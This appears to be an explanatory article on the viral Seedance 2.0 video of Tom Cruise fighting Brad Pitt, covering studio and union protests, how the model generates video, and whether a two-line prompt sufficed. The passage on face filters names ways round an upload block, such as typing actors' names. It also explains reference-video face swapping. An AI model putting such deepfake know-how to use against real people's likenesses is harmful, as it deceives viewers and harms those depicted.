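# The Seedance 2.0 video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and Hollywood's response

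## The clip, the people involved and what happened in February 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Irish film director Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second video on X in which Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight on what looks like the roof of a ruined building. Neither actor took part. Robinson had made the video with Seedance 2.0, an artificial intelligence (AI) video model that the Chinese company ByteDance had released days earlier. In his caption he attributed the result to a "2 line prompt". A prompt is the written instruction a user gives a generative model.

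Much of the alarm that followed was based on that caption. If two lines of text could produce a fight scene this polished, much of the work studios pay actors, stunt performers and effects artists to do might soon cost very little. The games site Kotaku reported that Aron Peterson, a software developer with experience in visual effects, doubted the caption and suspected that the model had also had footage of real stuntmen to work from.

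### What the clip shows

The two men, both in black, start at opposite ends of a bare concrete platform above a city. They run at each other, punch and duck, and Cruise finishes the fight with a roundhouse kick, according to the entertainment site mxdwn. The video then ends abruptly, as Corbelle Fraga noted in *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt*. It cuts between several angles, and the camera moves a lot. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) mentions crisp sound effects and "haunting music". Cruise and Pitt last shared the screen in *Interview with the Vampire* in 1994, so the pairing was a novelty.

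Reporters disagreed about where the fight takes place. The New York Times described "a crumbling rooftop at twilight", mxdwn a balcony, and TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* the ruins of a city bridge. Stenzel (2026), in Entertainment Weekly's *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted*, placed it on an overpass in Los Angeles. All four were describing the same grey slab. The place is invented, so nothing outside the video can settle what it is, but "rooftop" is the most common description.

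Opinions of the clip's quality ranged from awe to irritation. *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm*, published by No Film School, a site for working filmmakers, gave a fairly cool assessment. The reviewer found the lighting and the flow of movement startlingly close to an expensive studio action film, but complained of too many cuts and thought the fighters seemed to be pulling their punches. The reviewer also pointed out that two men in plain black clothes on a nondescript roof are an easy subject, and suspected that recognisable landmarks or more natural costumes would have exposed the model's weaknesses.

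### The version about Jeffrey Epstein

Robinson posted more than one video of Cruise fighting Pitt, and news reports often treat them as one. In the main clip, the two men do not speak. Its famous caption begins "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2", followed by a joke that if the people who call Hollywood "cooked" are right, they may be cooked too.

A second post, captioned "Jeffrey Epstein knew too much", is also dated 11 February in the copy that the Irish broadcaster RTÉ embedded. In this one, the two men argue while fighting in a similar place. The fake Pitt accuses the fake Cruise of killing Epstein, the American financier and sex offender who died in a New York jail in 2019. The fake Cruise replies that Epstein "knew too much about our Russia operations" and that Pitt must now die as well. The dialogue is absurd, as Robinson intended, but Stenzel found both imitated voices strikingly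 close to the real ones.

Several reports treat this second video as the product of the two-line prompt. The Times' *Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026) says Robinson typed two lines and minutes later received the sequence with the Epstein dialogue. Trabucchi, in *The (fake) video that makes Hollywood tremble*, also merges the two videos. Stenzel's account, which keeps them apart, is preferable because it fits the captions of the posts. Robinson may have used an equally short prompt for the second video, but his caption of 11 February claims a two-line prompt only for the first. The distinction matters too because the silent fight copies the actors' faces and bodies, whereas the Epstein version also copies their voices and has them speak about a killing.

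The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning* describes later versions with different dialogue, character details and camera angles but the same desolate setting and core choreography. Robinson also set the pair against a robot, and Pitt alone against a "zombie ninja" with a sword.

### Who was involved

Robinson was a professional filmmaker. Born in Dublin in 1978 and now based in Los Angeles, he made his name with *Fifty Percent Grey*, a computer-animated short that earned an Oscar nomination in 2002, according to the biography published by Quinzaine des cinéastes, the Directors' Fortnight at Cannes. He moved into live action with *The Silent City*, a short about soldiers in a post-apocalyptic wasteland, and directed his first feature, the science-fiction film *The Last Days on Mars*, in 2013.

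He told The Times that he had made the video "as a dumb joke", though he also thought that many people in the industry had had "their heads in the sand" about what was coming. When the backlash came, he asked in a reply on X, "Should I be killed for typing 2 lines and pressing a button?" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*).

ByteDance, based in Beijing, is best known for creating TikTok. The New York Times put its value in private markets at $480 billion. The company had released its first Seedance model in June 2025, and the version before 2.0 had caused little anger in Hollywood. Seedance 2.0 reached users in China first, through ByteDance's video-editing app Jianying, and TechSpot reported that a wider release would follow through CapCut, another ByteDance editing app. At the time, the model generated 15-second clips, the same length as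 Robinson's.

Two American organisations led the response. One was the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, whose members include Disney, Netflix, Sony Pictures and Warner Bros. Discovery. Four months earlier, its chairman and chief executive, Charles Rivkin, had demanded that the American company OpenAI act against copyright infringement on its video service, Sora 2.

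SAG-AFTRA is the union of film, television and radio performers. It represents about 160,000 people according to TechRadar, or about 170,000 according to Stenzel. Its members include stunt performers, dancers, broadcasters and recording artists as well as actors, so a synthetic fight scene affects the work of more members than the two actors whose faces appear in it.

The studios and the union had overlapping but different complaints. Copyright protects works such as films and, often, the characters in them, but not an actor's face. United States law deals separately with a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. A generated video of Spider-Man therefore raises a question about a studio's property. Robinson's video shows two famous men but no obvious film character, so the question it raises is mainly about their likenesses. Rivkin's statement was about copyrighted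 works. SAG-AFTRA sided with the studios and also complained about the use of its members' voices and likenesses.

Several of the protests were cease-and-desist letters, which are formal demands that the recipient stop allegedly unlawful conduct. Lawyers usually send them before a lawsuit or in the hope of avoiding one. No judge has reviewed the claims in such a letter, so a recipient who ignores it risks being sued but doesn't violate a court order.

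### How far it spread

The clip spread quickly, though the view counts need some care. TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*, reporting on the MPA's statement of Thursday 12 February, gave it more than 1.2 million views on X. IBTimes UK counted 1.3 million within 48 hours of the post. On the evening of 13 February, Stenzel reported more than 1.4 million for the clip with the two-line caption and more than 3 million for the Epstein version. About two-thirds of those views went to the Epstein version, which has dialogue, and this may be why so many journalists took it for the original.

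Later reports gave larger totals but did not separate the two versions. Deseret News wrote of "millions of views" on 13 February, and Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026) reported more than 5 million on 16 February. Stenzel's two figures already came to about 4.4 million three days earlier, so 5 million is plausible as a total for both. All of these counts miss part of the audience, because other accounts on X were sharing the fight in their own posts by 11 February, and television programmes then showed it to people who had never seen Robinson's page.

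Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, brought the clip some of its attention by sharing it on 11 February with the words "It's likely over for us". Robinson's video was one of many. Within days of the model's release, users had made a new ending for *Game of Thrones*, a fight between Spider-Man and Captain America, and a reconciliation between the feuding rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake. An earlier Seedance video had also used an actor without asking. Scott Adkins, a martial-arts performer who appeared in *John Wick: Chapter 4*, had come across it by 8 February and remarked drily that he did not remember shooting it. The studios' complaints covered all of this material, and Robinson's 15-second clip became the best-known example.

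### The dates

Some reports, including Kotaku's, date Robinson's post to 10 February, although the post embedded in Kotaku's article shows 11 February. Stenzel wrote "Tuesday", which was the 10th. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a post made in Los Angeles on the evening of the 10th would be dated the 11th in Dublin or London.

Sources also disagree about the date of the MPA's first statement. *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026) puts it on a Tuesday, whereas TheWrap and TechRadar put it on Thursday 12 February. Thursday is much more likely, because the clip had barely appeared, if at all, by the preceding Tuesday, the 10th.

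- **11 February:** Robinson posts the Cruise–Pitt clip and the Epstein version.
- **12 February:** The MPA publicly calls on ByteDance to stop infringing copyright.
- **13 February:** SAG-AFTRA condemns Seedance 2.0.
- **13 February:** Disney sends ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter.
- **By 15 February:** Paramount sends a letter of its own.
- **15 February:** ByteDance promises to strengthen its safeguards, the filters and checks meant to stop forbidden output.
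- **20 February:** The MPA sends ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter.

The MPA and ByteDance reached an agreement in August 2026, as Knapp (2026) reported in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*.

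## How Seedance 2.0 turns text and reference files into video

Seedance 2.0 almost certainly uses diffusion, in which a neural network starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a video remains. The network in the earlier Seedance models is a transformer, which splits its input into many small pieces and calculates how strongly each piece should depend on the others. Chatbots also use transformers, but on pieces of text instead of video.

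ByteDance has explained the design in detail only for the first model in the series. *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes it from compression to training, and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) outlines how that model's successor makes sound. The company disclosed far less about version 2.0. *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) is almost entirely about test results. *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) mentions a "sparse architecture", which usually means that each calculation uses only part of the network or only some of its possible connections. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

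| Version | Output | Reference files | Published design details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 1.0 (June 2025) | Silent video, up to 1080p | A starting image | Compression factors, network layout, training stages, data filtering |
| Seedance 1.5 pro (December 2025) | Video with sound | A starting image | Two-branch network, outline of training |
| Seedance 2.0 (February 2026) | 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, 480p or 720p | Up to 9 images, 3 videos and 3 audio clips | A "unified" and "sparse" architecture, with no specifics |
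| Seedance 2.5 (July 2026) | Up to 30 seconds per generation, with extensions | Up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips | Builds on the architecture of 2.0 |

The main steps probably carried over between versions, since Team Seedance described the whole series as having a unified architecture, though the exact numbers may have changed.

### Compressing the video

Raw video contains too many numbers for a transformer to handle directly. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a test of video models on scientific subjects, used Seedance 2.0 to generate 15-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second. Each clip has 360 frames of 921,600 pixels, or about 332 million pixels in total. Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a clip contains almost a billion numbers.

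A separate network, a variational autoencoder, makes this manageable. Its encoder turns video into a much smaller set of numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into frames. The encoder in Seedance 1.0 shrinks the video by a factor of 4 in time and by 16 in both height and width. A block of 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 pixels therefore becomes a single position, which the model describes with 48 numbers. For the 15-second clip this gives:

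- 360 ÷ 4 = 90 slices of time
- 720 ÷ 16 = 45 positions from top to bottom
- 1280 ÷ 16 = 80 positions from left to right

Multiplying the three gives 324,000 positions. At 48 numbers each, they hold about 15.6 million numbers, 64 times fewer than the original. (The encoder treats the opening frame separately so that it can also compress still images, which changes the real count slightly.)

The compression loses some information. Gao and colleagues pointed out that the quality of the autoencoder limits how realistic the final video can be, because any detail the decoder can't reconstruct will be missing from it. They trained the autoencoder partly against a second network that learned to detect flaws in its reconstructions, which helped with fine textures.

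Seedance 1.0 also saved computation by generating video at 480p first. Another diffusion model then enlarged the video to 720p or 1080p and added detail. Team Seedance called both 480p and 720p "native" resolutions of version 2.0 but did not explain the term. It may mean that 720p no longer needs the enlarging step.

### Removing the noise

During training, the engineers mix noise into a real video and train the network to work out which part of the mixture is noise. Seedance 1.0 uses a form of diffusion called flow matching. Gao and colleagues named the method without printing its formula, but the standard version is short:

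xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

L(θ) = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

The first line makes the noisy mixture and the second measures the network's error. The symbols mean the following:

- x₀ is a real training video in compressed form.
- ε is random noise, with as many numbers as x₀.
- t is the share of noise, from 0 (a clean video) to 1 (pure noise).
- xₜ is the mixture of the two.
- c is the guidance, meaning the caption and any starting image.
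- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, its weights.
- v is the network's prediction of ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the video to the noise.
- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between prediction and truth.
- E means the average over many videos, noise samples and values of t.
- L is the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible.

Suppose one of the 15.6 million numbers is 2 in the real video, the noise for it is −1, and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.5, and the correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3. If the network predicts −3, subtracting t times that prediction from the mixture gives the original number, since 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.

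Longer and sharper videos need more noise in training. Their neighbouring pixels and frames are so similar that light noise hides very little, and a network trained with light noise would learn only to touch up a picture that is already visible. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted training towards higher values of t for these videos.

When a user asks for a new video, the system has no x₀ to recover, so it fills all the positions with random numbers and sets t to 1. The network predicts a direction, and the system moves every number a small distance the opposite way, lowers t and repeats. The early steps mostly settle the layout and broad movement, while later ones add detail. Because the network works on the whole clip at once, the end of a punch can influence its beginning. The decoder then turns the finished numbers into frames.

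ByteDance hasn't published how many steps Seedance 2.0 takes. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026), a study of how to control video generators, ran the comparable models MiniMax-H3 and Wan 2.2 with 40 to 50 steps. Seedance 1.0's engineers used distillation, training a copy of the network to reach similar results in fewer steps. Distillation and other engineering work made generation more than ten times faster. A 5-second 1080p video took 41.4 seconds to generate on an Nvidia L20 chip.

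The transformer's layout also saves time. Comparing each of 324,000 positions with every other would take about 105 billion comparisons per layer. In Seedance 1.0, some layers compare positions only within one slice of time, which would cut the number to about 1.2 billion for the same clip. Other layers link the slices by comparing positions within a small window of the picture across the full length of the video.

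### How the prompt guides the picture

The network learns from videos paired with long captions that describe actions, camera movements, appearance and style. Most users write much shorter prompts, so Seedance 1.0 uses a language model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to expand them into detailed captions. The first version of this model sometimes changed the user's meaning, so the engineers trained it further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

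If Seedance 2.0 has a similar rewriter, it expands a two-line prompt into a longer description before the video network receives it, so many of the details come from software rather than the user.

Another language model converts the caption into numbers, which enter the transformer alongside the compressed picture, so the caption can affect every part of the frame at every step. For a video with several shots, Seedance 1.0 uses a separate caption for each shot and keeps them in order, so a single generation can include cuts between camera angles. One launch demonstration of Seedance 2.0 shows a sword fight in a bamboo forest, and its prompt specifies a slow push-in, a fast pan and a switch to ultra-slow motion as the blades meet.

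### Making the sound with the picture

Older video generators needed a separate program to add sound to the finished video, but Seedance 1.5 pro generates video and sound together. Its transformer has two branches, and a joint module passes information between them during generation. As a result, lip movements can match speech, and impacts can match their sounds, without anyone aligning them afterwards.

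In Seedance 2.0, ByteDance moved from what it called synchronised generation to a "unified" system for picture and sound, but again gave no technical details. The model produces stereo sound and can combine music, background noise and voices. Users can also supply an audio clip as a reference for a voice or rhythm.

### Training and its undisclosed data

Engineers trained Seedance 1.0 in stages, starting with small still images, then clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames a second, and then larger pictures and 24 frames a second. Next they trained it on a hand-picked set of high-quality videos. Finally, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared videos, and three networks learned to predict their preferences, one for basic accuracy, one for motion, and one for visual appeal. The engineers then adjusted Seedance to produce videos that these networks scored highly.

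Gao and colleagues wrote that the videos came from "diverse public and licensed repositories". They did not name the repositories or the works, or say how much of the material was public and how much was licensed. A publicly available video, such as a film trailer on an open website, can still be under copyright. The engineers cut the videos into clips of up to 12 seconds, removed near-duplicates and unsafe material, and cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles where they could.

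ByteDance has not identified the films, series or performances in Seedance 2.0's training data, so outsiders cannot tell from the company's publications how the model learned what Tom Cruise looks like.

### What reference files add

Seedance 2.0 accepts reference files along with the text prompt because a photograph specifies a particular face better than a description such as "a man in his forties with a square jaw", which fits millions of people. Users can upload up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* gives a combined limit of twelve files.

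The prompt specifies how each reference file should be used. In one of ByteDance's demonstrations, the first image contains a shooting script, the second shows the character, the third the setting and the fourth the props. ByteDance's stated policy requires identity verification or prior legal authorisation for portraits of real people.

A reference image guides how a face looks by giving the network a clean example to match while it removes noise from the new video. Seedance 1.0 used a simpler version of this, which attached a noise-free starting frame to the noisy input, with a mask marking which frame the user had supplied. ByteDance hasn't explained how 2.0 handles references that don't appear as complete frames in the output. Its transformer presumably compares parts of the new picture with parts of the reference image, much as it compares positions within the video.

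A reference video can set the movement, timing and camera work of a new video. This allows video-to-video generation, which keeps the movement of an existing video but changes its people, setting or style. One method uses a depth map, which records how far each point in a frame is from the camera. Depth maps preserve poses and camera movement but not colour or most of what makes a face recognisable. *Neural Rendering Compiler* used this method with Wan 2.2 and added reference images to supply the appearance. Whatever method Seedance 2.0 uses internally, a user can combine a filmed fight with pictures of other people. Aron Peterson suspected that the Cruise–Pitt clip was made in a similar way.

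Copying a movement is harder than copying a face, judging by ByteDance's own tests. Raters gave Seedance 2.0 3.18 out of 5 for matching a subject in a reference image and 3.35 for matching one in a reference video. It scored only 2.64 for matching a movement, though every rival scored below 2, and 2.37 for combining a person's picture with an audio clip. For preserving a supplied first frame while copying motion, it scored 2.71, against 4.31 for Kling 3 Omni, made by the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kling kept the frame almost intact but produced weaker movement afterwards.

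Seedance 2.0 can also edit existing footage, for example by replacing a character, or continue a scene beyond its last frame. It was mediocre at extending videos, scoring 1.93 out of 3 for carrying out the task, compared with 2.78 for Google's Veo 3.1. But Veo 3.1 could extend only videos it had made itself.

### Test results and known errors

The most detailed test of Seedance 2.0 is ByteDance's own benchmark, SeedVideoBench 2.0. Expert raters, some of them from advertising and game production, scored videos from 1 to 5. On videos made from text alone, Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75 for motion, compared with 3.10 for Kling 3.0. About 98% of its videos scored at least 3 for motion and 67% at least 4, but only 10% scored 5. The model also ranked first for following prompts, visual appeal and all three measures of sound.

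These results deserve some caution because ByteDance chose the tasks and organised the ratings. Some categories also seem very small. In combat scenes made from a starting image, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.63 for motion, a full point above the next best model, but all the scores in that category are multiples of one-seventh or one-eighth, which suggests that raters saw only seven or eight clips per model. The demonstration videos are even weaker evidence, because The Decoder thought ByteDance had almost certainly picked the best from a larger batch.

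Public preference tests are more independent. Arena, a site founded by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, shows visitors two videos from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo scores, as in chess. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1,450 points, 79 ahead of Veo 3.1. By the usual Elo formula, that lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. When the models started from an image, Seedance 2.0 led by 29 points, which corresponds to about 54%. Several rivals produced sharper 1080p video, so viewers evidently cared about more than resolution.

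The lead soon shrank. Arena (2026) still ranked ByteDance first for text-to-video on 12 May, with 1,457 points from 22,185 votes, but an Alibaba model was only 22 points behind. In a June snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, another blind-vote ranking, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 points, more than 110 points ahead of every other model. For silent video, HappyHorse led by 84 points.

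Team Seedance acknowledged several kinds of error:

- small deformations of bodies and objects, and implausible movement in unusual situations
- visual noise and distorted audio
- lip movements that fail to match the speech when several people talk
- characters whose appearance changes, or who disappear or appear twice, in scenes with several people
- faulty written text, and edits that alter parts of the picture the user wanted to keep

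A fight between two men avoids some of these problems, notably those with written text and large groups. Trying again after a bad result was also fairly cheap. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists a price of $0.30 per second for 720p video with sound, or $4.50 for 15 seconds.

### What Seedance 2.5 changed

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model generates up to 30 seconds of video at once, twice the previous maximum, and users can extend the result repeatedly into a video several minutes long. At 24 frames a second, 30 seconds is 720 frames. If the model used the same compression factors as Seedance 1.0, those frames would become 648,000 positions at 720p.

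Longer generations reduce the need to join clips. *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026), a review on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the usual problems with joins: a character's face changes slightly, warm light turns cold, or a handheld camera suddenly becomes fixed. Fixing these problems can take longer than generating the clips.

The limit on reference files rose from 12 to 50. Users can also supply a "clay render", a rough animation of grey 3D figures without surface detail, to set the positions, movement and camera path. The model then adds the appearance. This lets a director check the staging of a fight before paying for finished video.

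Local editing lets users change one part of a scene, such as the colour of a bottle on a table, without generating the whole clip again, as they previously had to. Users can also put timestamps in the prompt to set when an action or a cut occurs. One demonstration changes the camera movements in a scene but keeps the characters and their actions. ByteDance also tried to reduce the shiny skin and excessive colour typical of AI video, but it concedes that complex motion and interactions between several people remain unreliable.

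In October 2026 ByteDance announced a 4K version, which some film and television companies are testing, according to DoNews' *Seedance2.5* page. They can try ideas in cheap 480p drafts before making the video in 4K.

### Where Seedance stands in late 2026

Seedance is still among the leading video models, but others now score about as well. In an August snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, version 2.0 was first with 1,191 points, followed by MiniMax H3 with 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash with 1,182. These gaps are too small to rank the three reliably. MiniMax H3 has downloadable weights, so people can run it on their own hardware. *Best AI Video Model in August 2026* (2026), a summary of the Artificial Analysis rankings by the software vendor invideo, placed Seedance 2.0 third for videos made from text, behind the same two models. In a later edition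 of the image-to-video ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Gemini Omni Flash led for silent video with 1,368 points.

*ProxyGenBench* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better picture of version 2.5. It tested how well five models turn rough reference videos into finished scenes. Most of the team worked at Tencent, a competitor of ByteDance, and an AI model scored the results against fixed checklists. Seedance 2.5 had the highest average on tasks without separate audio references, at 0.678 out of 1, followed by Kling 4.0 at 0.663 and Wan 3.0 at 0.644. Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax-H3 both scored 0.615.

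In 14 matched pairs of videos from the same test, adding a reference video raised the score for keeping a scene's layout consistent between shots from 0.833 to 0.952. With more detailed references, all five models followed the layout and movement more closely but did worse at filling in missing detail and correcting flaws in the rough animation. Every model rarely met all twelve structural requirements. In cases without separate audio, Seedance 2.0 did best, meeting them all 17% of the time, while Seedance 2.5 did so 14% of the time.

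## Was a two-line prompt enough to make the clip?

A two-line prompt may have been enough. Seedance 2.0 could produce a 15-second fight with several camera angles from text alone, so Robinson's account is technically plausible. The main evidence against it is that his clip resembles footage of two stuntmen that Aron Peterson reported finding on Seedance's website. If the resemblance is as close as Peterson thought, Robinson probably used more than two lines of text.

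### Robinson's account

Robinson wrote in his caption that the clip came from a two-line prompt, but he did not include the prompt. When people attacked him for making the video, he said he had typed two lines and pressed a button. This is a stronger claim than the caption because it rules out uploading pictures or video.

The Times published a similar account in March. It reported that the video appeared minutes after Robinson typed the prompt, and that his reaction was "Oh shit". He also asked why a Marvel production would spend seven months simulating a tidal wave if a prompt could give a comparable result in minutes. The Times was describing the Epstein version, so it is unclear whether the silent clip also took minutes. Robinson did not mention in any of these statements how many attempts he made or whether he uploaded reference files.

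Some journalists claimed more than his caption did. Deseret News (2026) reported that he said the tool had made the scene "entirely on its own". Seedance users can include reference files by mentioning them in the prompt, and The Decoder printed an example that asked for the camera movement from an uploaded video. A two-line prompt could easily ask for the fight from one video to be copied, with Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt as the fighters on a rooftop. The caption could therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what went into the clip.

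### Peterson's challenge

Peterson published his doubts on his website, Shokunin Studio, around 18 February, a week after Robinson's post. He thought the clip looked too good because it lacked the errors he expected from AI video, which appeared in other Seedance demonstrations. He suspected a "bog standard video to video workflow" in which pictures of the two actors supplied the faces (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*).

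Peterson then looked at Seedance's website and, by his account, found green-screen footage within ten seconds of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. ByteDance had used it for a different demonstration, with a prompt that turned the men into anime characters. He put the two fights side by side in a YouTube video. He inferred that a crew had filmed the stuntmen from several angles, and that someone had run each angle through Seedance separately and joined the results for marketing. He ended by asking Robinson and ByteDance whether the input had also included the green-screen footage and face references.

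Several outlets treated this as conclusive. Redmond accused ByteDance of faking its results to build hype. Kotaku was a little more careful, writing that the clip was "probably" existing footage with the faces and background replaced. But its article ended with the television writer David Slack calling the whole thing a con.

The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video* reached a similar verdict, even though its writer could not find the stunt footage on Seedance's site. The links to further examples all led to error pages, and the writer wondered whether the reference videos were behind a paywall. Peterson's side-by-side video was convincing enough without them. All three articles rely on Peterson's work, so they add very little evidence of their own.

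### Does matching choreography prove that he used stunt footage?

The match is the only part of Peterson's case that could nearly settle the question. Two fights can easily share a punch or a kick by accident, but a long sequence is much less likely to match that way. If a fight has eight moves and each is one of five common ones, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sequences, so two people inventing fights independently would almost never choose the same one. A chance match is more likely than that in practice, because film fights follow conventions and a model tends to reproduce the patterns that were most common in its training data.

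Coincidence is a poor explanation for the similarity if the videos match blow for blow, with the same timing, but a fairly good one if they share only an opening charge, some punches and a kick. No one appears to have published a move-by-move comparison.

Even a perfect match would not show which video came first. Peterson wrote a week after Robinson posted, and the green-screen demonstration could have gone online in between. Someone could have taken Robinson's clip, used Seedance to replace the actors with anonymous men in front of a green screen, and made the anime version from that. This seems unlikely, because anyone at ByteDance would have had little apparent reason to do it, especially with a video that was causing the company so much trouble.

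More plausibly, the stuntmen never existed. Seedance can presumably generate two men sparring in front of a green screen as readily as two film stars on a roof. ByteDance Seed described the people in its character references as "either AI-generated or properly licensed" in a note to its launch post. The note covers only the demonstrations in that post, but it suggests that the company sometimes used synthetic people as source material. If it did so here, nobody would have had to choreograph or film a fight, but Robinson's clip would still have needed a reference video, so "two lines" would still be an incomplete description.

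The launch post, dated 12 February, gives the prompts for nine demonstrations, including a pair of figure skaters, a Charleston and a sword duel. None is an anime fight based on green-screen footage, but Peterson may have found the footage in the separate "curated showcase" on ByteDance's product page for *Seedance 2.0*.

His theory about how the clip was assembled is weaker than the match. He took the several camera angles as a sign that someone had generated each shot separately, but Seedance 2.0 can include several shots in one generation. The clip is also exactly as long as the model's maximum output at the time and stops abruptly, as one would expect from a single generation that reached the limit. An editor joining separate shots could have ended the fight properly. A single generation could still have used stunt footage, because Robinson could have uploaded a reference video that already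 contained the cuts.

### Camera movement

Peterson also argued that AI generators are "really bad" at realistic camera movement, especially the shake of a handheld camera. This was a fair description of older models. He conceded that Seedance 2.0 was newer and more reliable, but still thought a short prompt could not produce a full fight from several angles.

ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, has test results for videos made from text alone, which are the relevant ones here. The scores for motion, out of 5, were:

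| Type of prompt | Seedance 1.5 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced camera movement | 2.31 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Special camera shots | 2.08 | 3.08 | 3.92 |
| Combined shot instructions | 2.29 | 3.00 | 3.86 |
| Editing rhythm | 2.43 | 3.14 | 4.21 |
| Intense sports motion | 2.00 | 2.86 | 3.79 |
| Physical feedback | 1.69 | 3.00 | 3.46 |

ByteDance also ran these tests itself, with perhaps 7 to 14 videos in each category, and no category measures handheld shake separately. But the improvement over Seedance 1.5 is large enough that experience with earlier models was a poor guide to what version 2.0 could do in February.

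ByteDance reported that the model can plan its own sequence of shots, so a short prompt that doesn't mention the camera may still produce camera movement and several cuts. The model was better at moving the camera than at following specific camera instructions, scoring 3.00 for following prompts that asked for special shots. Robinson could have got an attractive handheld look without much control over it.

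The absence of the usual errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to post their best results. About 10% of Seedance 2.0's text-only videos received the top score for motion. If every attempt had that chance, the probability of at least one top-scoring video in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Some prompts are harder than others, so the probability for a fight could be lower. Robinson's account of two lines and one button suggests a single attempt, but he never said he made only one.

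### The punches that miss

Peterson's most quoted argument points to punches that visibly miss, even though the other man reacts as if they had landed. Stunt performers miss on purpose to avoid hurting each other. In a purely AI-generated video, he argued, "a hit should always be a very clearly visible hit."

That argument would work for software that simulates solid bodies colliding, but Seedance generates video that resembles its training videos. In most filmed fights, the performers miss on purpose and the camera angle hides the gap. A model that can produce a convincing sword duel was almost certainly trained on staged fights, and could easily have learned the missed punch along with the reaction to it. The model also has difficulty with contact between bodies. It scored 3.46 for physical feedback, the way objects respond to forces, which is lower than its scores for camera work. A text-only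 clip could therefore contain missed punches because the model imitated stunt work or because it placed a fist badly.

Evidence of this sort should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more probable under one explanation than the other:

odds after = odds before × P(missed punches, if he used stunt footage) ÷ P(missed punches, if he used text alone)

Suppose a visible miss appears in 95% of clips based on stunt footage and 80% of text-only fights. Seeing a miss would then multiply the odds that Robinson used stunt footage by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. The 95% and 80% are invented, but any realistic pair would give a similarly small change.

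The reviewer at No Film School had noticed the pulled punches several days before Peterson wrote about them, and found them funny in a video with no real people in it. The reviewer described the clip as fully generated and said it was not made by pasting faces onto stuntmen. The review also says the clip came from a Chinese company before Robinson posted it, which contradicts his account, but this may simply refer to the maker of the model. The review gives no source for either claim.

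The quality of the fighting is slight evidence against the use of trained stuntmen. Tilly (2026), in *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*, reported that Simu Liu, who starred in Marvel's martial-arts film *Shang-Chi*, mocked the choreography as terrible by the standards of the genre. No Film School's reviewer also thought it looked unprofessional. Two trained stuntmen would normally do better, though they might have kept the fight simple for a technical demonstration.

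### Where the faces came from

Peterson's theory requires someone to have given Seedance pictures of Cruise and Pitt. At launch, The Decoder reported that the service was blocking realistic human faces in uploads. The model was then available only as a test version on Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese site for making images and video. If the block worked, it should have stopped an ordinary user from uploading photographs of the two actors. It might also have stopped footage of two stuntmen.

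This is a real problem for the theory, but it doesn't rule it out. The filter may have failed, or the stuntmen's faces may have been too small or blurred to trigger it. ByteDance employees could presumably work without the block, and a filmmaker with special access might have too. Robinson didn't say in his caption which service he used.

Typing the actors' names would have avoided a check on uploaded faces. Cruise and Pitt appear in so many films, trailers and interviews that a model trained on a large collection of videos could well have learned what they look like. We therefore can't infer much from the likenesses about whether Robinson uploaded anything. He could also have used a reference video for the fight and the actors' names for the faces.

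### The same fight in other versions

Robinson's variations are better evidence of whether a two-line prompt was enough than the camera work or the punches. According to The Express Tribune, the variations kept the same core choreography. Stenzel, who compared the captioned clip with the Epstein version, mentioned only a "similar location".

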